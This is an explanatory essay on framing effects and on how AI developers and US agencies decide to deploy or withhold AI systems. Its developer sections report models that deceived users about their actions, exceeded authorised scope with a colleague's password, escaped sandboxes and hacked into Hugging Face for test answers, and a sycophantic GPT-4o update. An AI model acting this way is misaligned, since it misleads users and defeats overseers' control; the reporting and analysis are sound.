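# How organisations decide whether to deploy or withhold AI systems, and how framing shapes the choice

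## The decision to deploy or withhold, and what a framing effect is

An organisation that has built or bought an AI system must decide whether to put it into use. Many companies, hospitals and public agencies make this decision through a formal review, in which named people examine evidence about the system before anyone may rely on it. Somebody has to choose the words and numbers used to present that evidence. Psychologists have shown since the early 1980s that such choices can change what people decide even when the facts stay the same.

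Suppose a hospital's review group is considering a system that screens X-rays for signs of cancer. The system gave the right answer on 950 of 1,000 test images. The group's summary could describe it as "95% accurate" or "wrong in 5% of cases". Both descriptions give the same information, and neither shows how many of the 50 errors were missed cancers and how many were false alarms. If the group would approve the system after reading one description but withhold it after reading the other, its decision shows a framing effect, which is a change in choice or judgement caused by the description rather than the facts.

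Approval and refusal are the two ends of a range. To deploy a system means to put it into use, whether by releasing it to customers or by using it inside an organisation. Withholding means deciding, for a time or permanently, not to deploy a system that the organisation could put into use. The hospital could deploy this one on every scan, only in one clinic, or only as a second reader behind a radiologist. It could also withhold the system until more tests come in, or turn it down for good. An organisation that deploys a system can still withdraw it later if its errors are worse in daily use than in testing.

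The hospital is an adopter, an organisation that decides whether to use an AI system in its own work. The company that built the system is a developer, and it decided earlier whether to release the system. A developer that runs its own model internally is also an adopter. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025), uses "provider" for a developer that places its system on the market and "deployer" for an adopter, which uses a system under its own authority.

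### The disease problem and the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) published the best-known demonstration of framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, then chose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose A.

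Another 155 students read the same story with the results stated as deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78% chose D. Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Support for the certain option fell from 72% to 22% when only the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that they had seen the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, but the figures they published are for the students.

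Later work has found a less consistent effect. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, showed people slightly modified versions of both problems, one after the other. A majority chose the certain option both times, 71% when the text described outcomes as lives saved and 55% when it described them as deaths. Seeing both versions may have shrunk the gap. Part of the effect also comes from incomplete descriptions, since "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions* compared 81 variants of the problem in samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual pattern grew, vanished or reversed depending on whether the options named the good outcome, the bad one or both. A considerable effect remained when the design balanced the descriptions.

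The classic explanation begins with the reference point, the state against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people normally think of small outcomes as changes rather than as states of total wealth. The word "saved" puts the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" puts it at no deaths, so every death is a loss.

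In prospect theory, the two psychologists' general account of choice under risk, gains and losses have different values. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the value function below from 25 graduate students' choices about money. The numbers are medians across the students.

v(x) = x^0.88 when x is a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 when x is a loss

An exponent below 1 means that each further unit counts for a little less than the one before. Now put the disease problem through the formula, with lives in place of dollars. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving 600 is worth about 278, and a third of that is 93, so the certain option wins. Stated as deaths, the certain loss of 400 comes to about −439. The gamble comes to two-thirds of −627, or −418, so the gamble wins. (The full theory also replaces stated probabilities with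 decision weights. They barely move the first comparison and widen the second.)

In the deaths version, the curvature determines which option people prefer, because the 2.25 multiplies both options. Loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than an equal gain, matters when a single option combines gains and losses. The students would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could otherwise win about $202. Replacing radiologists with a screening system also combines gains and losses, because the system will find some cancers they would have missed and miss some they would have found. If the students' ratio applied to medicine, which is doubtful, the review group would want about two newly found cancers for every newly missed one before it saw the gains and losses as balanced.

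A group can also judge the system from more than one reference point. Tversky and Kahneman thought the reference point was usually the state to which a person had adapted, but that norms, expectations or an unrealistic hope could set it instead. An error rate of 5% is a gain for a hospital whose radiologists err in 8% of cases, but a loss for one that had hoped for no errors. After a year of use, the staff have adapted to the system, and withdrawing it counts as a loss. Interested parties know that the reference point matters. When a proposal would have passed some of the costs of card payments on to customers, the credit-card industry asked for the price difference to be labelled a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge".

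### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) argued that research on positive and negative wording looked contradictory because different studies had used "framing" to mean different things. The paper divided framing into three types.

In risky-choice framing, the type in the disease problem, wording affects people's willingness to take a risk. Suppose the hospital expects 600 cancers among next year's scans. Its radiologists will reliably find 400. The new system will find either 500 or 300, with even odds, depending on how well it works with the hospital's older machines. Prospect theory predicts that decision-makers will tend to stay with the radiologists if their briefing counts cancers found, and to choose the system if it counts cancers missed (200 for certain, against even odds of 100 or 300).

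Attribute framing, which involves no gamble, changes how people rate something by changing how one of its properties is described, as with the 95% and the 5%. In the standard example, *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988) found that consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat", though the gap narrowed once they had tasted it. For a hospital, the closest equivalent to tasting is a trial on its own scans. The evidence for attribute framing in AI is mixed. Hunsicker and colleagues found that describing a system by its accuracy or its error changed how trustworthy it seemed but not which system people chose. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (Sánchez Olszewski, 2024) found no significant effect on simulated hiring decisions.

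In goal framing, a message urges an action by describing either what the audience gains by acting or what it forgoes by not acting. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, describes an experiment by Meyerowitz and Chaiken on breast self-examination. Women who read that skipping the examination lowers the chance of finding a treatable tumour were more likely to examine themselves than women who read that doing it raises the chance. A vendor could likewise tell the hospital that it will catch more cancers early with the system, or fewer without it.

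Negative wording therefore doesn't always make reviewers cautious. Its effect depends on which failure it describes and whose failure it is. An error rate makes the system look worse and favours withholding it. A count of missed cancers can make a gamble on an untried system more attractive, and a warning about the harm of going without the system strengthens the case for deployment.

### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

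How harshly to judge a framing effect depends on whether the two descriptions mean the same thing. Druckman separates two bodies of research on this basis. Equivalence framing describes the same facts in logically equivalent ways, such as 95% employment or 5% unemployment. Emphasis framing stresses one relevant consideration over another. For example, people's opinions of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

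Two descriptions differ only in framing if neither could be true while the other was false, as with "95% accurate" and "wrong in 5% of cases". "This system will make screening safer" and "this system will clear the backlog sooner" are different claims, because a system might do either without the other.

The standard theory of rational choice assumes that equivalent descriptions of a problem should produce the same order of preference, which Tversky and Kahneman call description invariance. A review group violates this assumption if it approves the system when told it is "95% accurate" but refuses it when told it is "wrong in 5% of cases". Nothing about the system can justify both decisions. One of them looks like an error, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman accepted that acting on the first description to hand can be justifiable, because working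 through the alternatives takes effort.

The group can better defend changing its mind when the frames emphasise safety or efficiency. A member who had thought only about missed cancers may reasonably change sides after reading that patients wait six weeks for a result, because this is new information that bears on the decision. Drawing on research on voters and public opinion, Druckman concludes that people mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way, despite isolated cases of incompetence. The danger in emphasis is selection, since a memo that covers speed and omits safety can mislead its readers even if everything in it is true.

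Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. In surveys from the mid-1970s that Druckman cites, 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. The verbs look interchangeable, much as "not approve" and "block" do on a review form. The effect of question order is harder to classify. When interviewers asked whether the United States should admit Communist newspaper reporters, 36% of respondents said yes, compared with 73% when a question about American reporters in Communist countries came first. The wording was the same, but Druckman places this nearer to emphasis framing because the earlier question makes respondents think about treating both sides alike.

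### Whether equivalent wordings carry information

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logically equivalent wordings can give people different information, so responding differently to them is not necessarily an error. They called two wordings information equivalent only when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Speakers choose their wording for reasons, and listeners can often work out those reasons.

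Sher and McKenzie (2008), in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that if a speaker is more likely to use wording A when some background fact is true than when it is false, a listener who hears A should think the fact more probable than a listener who hears wording B. As an invented example, suppose that half of all screening systems beat the usual standard. Engineers describe 90% of the better systems and 60% of the worse ones by their accuracy, and the rest by their error rate. A reader who sees "95% accurate" should then put the chance that the system beats the standard at 60%, while one who sees "wrong in 5% of cases" should put it at 20%.

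Experiments suggest that people do speak and listen in this way. In one, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When three rolls came up black, 83% reported the number of blacks if black was the rare colour on the die, against 36% if it was the common one. People tended to name the colour that had come up more often than expected. Listeners noticed such habits. Among participants who had one full and one empty glass, those asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely to supply the glass that had started full than those asked for "a half-full cup".

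Another experiment is closer to an organisation's decision. In 1989, Duchon and colleagues found that people playing supervisors gave a research team a larger budget when its record was presented as 30 successful projects out of 50 than when it was presented as 20 unsuccessful ones. Sher and McKenzie later asked participants to describe a team's record to a manager. The record was always the same, but participants were much more likely to report the successes when the team was brilliant than when it was incompetent. A supervisor who reads about 30 successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

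The main rival explanation, which Leong and colleagues (2017) consider alongside this one, is that a word like "lean" calls up pleasant associations. Recent evidence from another kind of sentence favours inference. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which 1,593 people read, for example, that girls do "just as well as" boys at maths, or the reverse. Sentences like these make the group named second the standard of comparison. Participants who were better at picking up implied meanings were more likely to judge that group more able. If careless reading explained the effect, they should have been less likely to do so, although this correlation cannot show that inference caused the effect.

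How much this excuses the review group depends on who chose the words. If a colleague could have written either sentence and chose "wrong in 5% of cases", the group may be right to take that as a warning. The choice of wording conveys nothing when a vendor advertises every product by its accuracy, or when a form has a fixed box for the error rate. A group that still reacts to the wording in those cases cannot defend its reaction as a response to leaked information.

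The reply is also weaker for choices between a certain and a risky option. When Sher and McKenzie let participants choose how to describe the disease programmes, 81% of those who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, against 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But the original problem describes both options in the same terms, and McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown how this could signal a recommendation for one over the other.

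They offer a different defence there, that people's preferences are often incomplete. A review group that has never settled how many false alarms it would accept for one more cancer found may have no ranking between deploying and withholding. Neither answer would then be a mistake by the group's own values, whichever wording prompted it. This defends each decision on its own, but not a hospital that approves one vendor's system and refuses another with identical test results because the second vendor reported its results as errors. The hospital would have no reason to give the vendor it turned away.

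## How AI developers decide whether to release a model

The largest AI developers use written safety policies, or frameworks, to decide whether to release a model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they tend to include a timetable for testing, a commitment to stop development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, and some form of internal and external oversight.

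OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes one such review step by step. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets Californian and European law, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides. Parts of the procedure may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

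### From test results to a recommendation

The Preparedness Framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.) OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

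OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability, "High" and "Critical". A threshold is a level of risk or performance, set in advance, that triggers a required action. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

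The review begins with automated tests. To find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, testers should also retrain it as an attacker might. A model that reaches the preset score on a test may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

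OpenAI staff put the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI describes the conclusion as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a test score alone doesn't decide it.

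If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews its safeguards. Staff list how harm could happen and match each possibility to a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users or limiting access to trusted customers. They then report how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions for release. OpenAI wants these demands to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The procedure therefore favours fixing and releasing a model, although a model whose safeguards keep failing stays unreleased.

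Much depends on the word "sufficiently", which OpenAI does not quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found it very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Under this rule, a release that adds danger compared with a world without such models may seem to add very little once a rival has released one.

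In August 2026, OpenAI had to act on incomplete evidence while testing a forthcoming model called Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It tightened security and paused any Astra work that didn't meet the new controls. After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have acted more than three weeks later.

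### Who can overrule whom

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates makes the final decision, and the Safety Advisory Group cannot veto it. The decision-maker can accept whatever risk remains and can decide without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

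OpenAI has pressed on against advice before. In January 2026, it told a separate council of advisers on wellbeing that it was going ahead with an erotic chatbot. The advisers were unanimously opposed and furious, according to press reports summarised in Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*. OpenAI shelved the project in March, after employees and investors had also raised concerns.

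Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework, but reviewers hear their doubts only if employees feel safe voicing them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly.

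Outside testers can report what they find, but they cannot block a release. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will assess its models from inside the company. They will have access to training data, monitoring systems and some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised them the same access as an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

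Apollo's terms give it some independence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, notes that Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo may also tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a similar procedure in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members, but they did not need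 the consent of either.

Anthropic had also committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument again changes the reference point, from the risk added by Anthropic's own model to the risk of leaving the field to its competitors.

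Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Once a model reaches a level, staff must write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The company releases the model only if a governance body within Google finds the argument adequate. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers large-scale use inside the company.

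### How OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released the model that had crossed the Critical threshold under the name GPT-6 Astra. It planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not release it.

The new model was in some ways better than the one it would have replaced. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and showed less "laziness", a tendency to give up too easily when a task becomes difficult.

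*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), published by Digital Trends, reported that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, including cases in which the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also reportedly tended to go beyond the task the user had authorised without checking back, and sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so could be risky. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

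Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it reported its work to users. In the statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. For example, if a user asks a model to publish a document and the user's password fails, a cautious model stops and asks, while a more persistent one looks for another way in, perhaps with a colleague's password that it finds in a shared file. Training that rewards a model for finishing the job can make it give up less often but overstep more often.

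Trait names such as "laziness" already imply a judgement. Stopping at an obstacle looks like laziness to a user who wanted the model to continue, but like staying within scope to one who didn't. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont's article for the Associated Press, described the reduction in laziness as greater persistence. Reviewers who measured laziness but not overreach would have rated GPT-6.1 Astra as a better model.

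Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the model fell short. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework are for dangerous capabilities, but this model's faults were in its conduct. The framework covers conduct in one place, where a developer can defend a highly capable model by showing that it follows instructions reliably and gives few signs of deception. But Jain's published remarks did not include any scores or a cut-off, what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, or who had made the final decision.

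Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but disagreed about what should follow. The Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects scientists' comments on the news, published their responses in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but he wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how such decisions are made. He also warned against simply training the model to do better on the tests it had failed, since the improvement might not hold elsewhere.

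Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step and asked for enforceable, government-led regulation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works if the model's faults are frequent and serious enough, but Baronchelli conceded that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

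News outlets described OpenAI's decision differently. In their headlines, the Associated Press used "delays", Business Standard used "shelves" and Digital Trends used "cancels". Of these, only "delays" implies that the model is still coming. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying base model in later GPT-6 models, so some of the work may reach users under another name.

### Reviews before internal and external use

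OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model can move from one stage to the next. OpenAI has cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back to meet its safety standards.

In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments that isolate it from other systems. OpenAI now keeps this training off the live internet. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. External deployment makes the model available to customers and the public.

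OpenAI's safeguards change as a model gains access to more systems. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Employees may later let the model use the wider internet and the company's messages and code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own good behaviour and on live monitoring, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A central system can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

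Internal use needs its own review because a model can harm outsiders before any customer has it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that, in one of several incidents, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. A day after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and whose database held the test answers.

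On 20 September another model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The company treated that pause as separate from its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

At each stage, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. As in the older framework, there is no fixed threshold for "sufficient". OpenAI says its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, which leaves some discretion over which conclusions they see. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, although in September its post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as something the company was still building towards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models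 safer* pointed out that the post's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and not internal or external deployment.

### The GPT-4o update and the open-weight model

In April 2025, a year and a half before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI faced a similar choice and released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the fault to several training changes that seem to have combined badly, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

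The update had done well in the standard tests and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new version and the company compares their responses with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the reviewers had no figures to support that impression. They relied on the favourable test results and approved the release. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout, and later called the release the wrong decision.

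The company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and users seemed happy. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise, but it was easier to make because this time OpenAI's tests had detected the deception, so nobody had to weigh a tester's unease against favourable test results.

OpenAI could take back the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers. It would not be able to take back the open-weight model it was preparing that year, because anyone can download such a model, change it and run it on their own hardware. OpenAI delayed the open-weight model twice. The first delay, in June 2025, was unrelated to safety. *OpenAI’s open model is delayed* (Zeff, 2025) reported that Altman wrote that the research team had done something unexpected and "quite amazing" that needed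 more time.

In July, a week before the planned launch, Altman announced a second delay to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", he wrote in a post that PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reproduced and Silicon UK also quoted. OpenAI was under pressure to move quickly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had won attention in January with cheap and capable open models. Safety may not have been the only reason to wait. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said the team wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis".

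Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this copy did not reach the High threshold.

A developer gains more by delaying a release if it can't recall the model afterwards, because any faults discovered later will remain in the released copies. When a developer can withdraw a model within days, a mistaken release does limited damage and reveals faults that tests missed, though users bear the harm in the meantime. A reviewer could therefore demand stronger evidence for an open-weight model than for a hosted one with the same test results, and this would not be a framing effect.

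### Caution or publicity

Developers who announce that a model is too risky to release have faced suspicion since at least 2019. In February of that year OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam and other abusive content. Some researchers accused the company of hype. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may be because the company had exaggerated the danger or because the staged release had given others time to prepare.

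The best evidence of caution in the decisions of 2026 is the delay and expense they caused. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI itself wrote of great cost and delays to its research. Its main rival, Anthropic, was not slowing down at the time. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough to continue, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

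The GPT-6.1 Astra announcement was also awkward publicity for OpenAI. The day before its annual conference for developers who build products on its models, the company told the public that its newest model misled users and overstepped its instructions.

The argument that publicity was the motive rests mostly on timing. Beaumont noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump and in the same week as a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general was already suing the company. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave each a reason to look responsible. This evidence is suggestive but weak. After a summer of incidents, almost any date would have been close to some hearing or lawsuit, and the company had to decide by about then on a model due in October.

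OpenAI later cited its training pause in support of a call by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for safety standards that would apply to every developer. It presented the pause as a sacrifice made without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar care, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Using the pause this way is consistent with having made it sincerely, since a company that gives something up for safety has good reason to publicise the sacrifice and to want its competitors to make the same one.

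An adopter that hears OpenAI has withheld a model may infer that the models the company does release have passed a demanding review. That inference is sound only if OpenAI would have withheld the model even without outside scrutiny. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts, which is a reason for some caution.

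## How public agencies, hospitals and companies decide whether to adopt an AI system

An organisation considering an AI system has to judge how well the system would perform in its own work and whether it would improve on the present arrangement. Developers, by contrast, review what a model can do, whoever uses it. Adopters usually have less information than developers because they rarely see the code or the training data. The National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025), a guide for US officials, lists these options for adopters: doing nothing, waiting, building a system in-house, buying one and using open-source tools. Some adopters have detailed written rules for choosing among them, but many have no rules.

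### The US federal rules, applied to a hospital

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises US federal agencies, issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum requirements for agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, health, safety or access to services. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. Intelligence agencies are exempt.

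The rules affect hospitals because the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large hospital system, and OMB presumes that AI used to diagnose or treat patients is high-impact. In April 2026 the VA listed 90 such uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

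Suppose the hospital considering the X-ray screening system belonged to the VA. Its staff would first have to test the system under conditions that resemble real use, and plan how to reduce the risks. If the vendor kept its code and data secret, the staff could still submit scans and examine the system's answers. They could also send the vendor scans to run through the system, although the vendor would then be testing its own product.

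Next, the staff would write an impact assessment. It must describe the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its costs, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and when the agency will reassess it. It must also compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and cover the effects of both using and not using AI. A reviewer who follows these requirements will therefore compare the system with the hospital's radiologists rather than with a standard of perfect accuracy.

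Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment and points out gaps. OMB gives the reviewer no veto. The comments go to the official who accepts the risk by signing the assessment. OMB wants this official to be as junior as appropriate, and preferably responsible for the results of the work the system will be used for. Such an official knows the work well but may also have asked for the system.

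The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets no minimum accuracy, so an agency can deploy a mediocre system if it has tested the system, documented its faults and found an official willing to accept them. The official can refuse to sign off, and an agency that has not completed the required steps must stop using the system. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let those affected appeal to a human.

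### Waivers, pilots and reclassification

An agency can also lawfully avoid a requirement if its Chief AI Officer waives it. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. OMB makes the officer who grants these waivers responsible for promoting AI in the agency as well.

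Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the safeguards where feasible. An official can also determine that a system in a category presumed to be high-impact does not qualify, because its output is not a principal basis for any decision.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the systems. When FedScoop contacted 28 of them, it found hardly any waivers, but several systems had been reclassified or had changed status. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. NASA said its only high-impact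 use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

Reclassification can be right, since an office assistant that drafts emails, for example, is probably not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But some agencies give no reasons, which makes their decisions hard for outsiders to assess. The Department of Homeland Security published its updated inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the risk information it had already filled in. The department did explain why it downgraded a visa database, saying that officers used it only as an advanced search function. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department,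 moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, though the tool had been operational since September 2025.

How an agency describes an AI system's role can determine how much scrutiny the system receives. OMB presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact, and so subject to more scrutiny, if its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which "supports" the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible on paper, but if a tool ranks 300 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, an agency could describe the ranking as a principal basis for the decision or as support for it.

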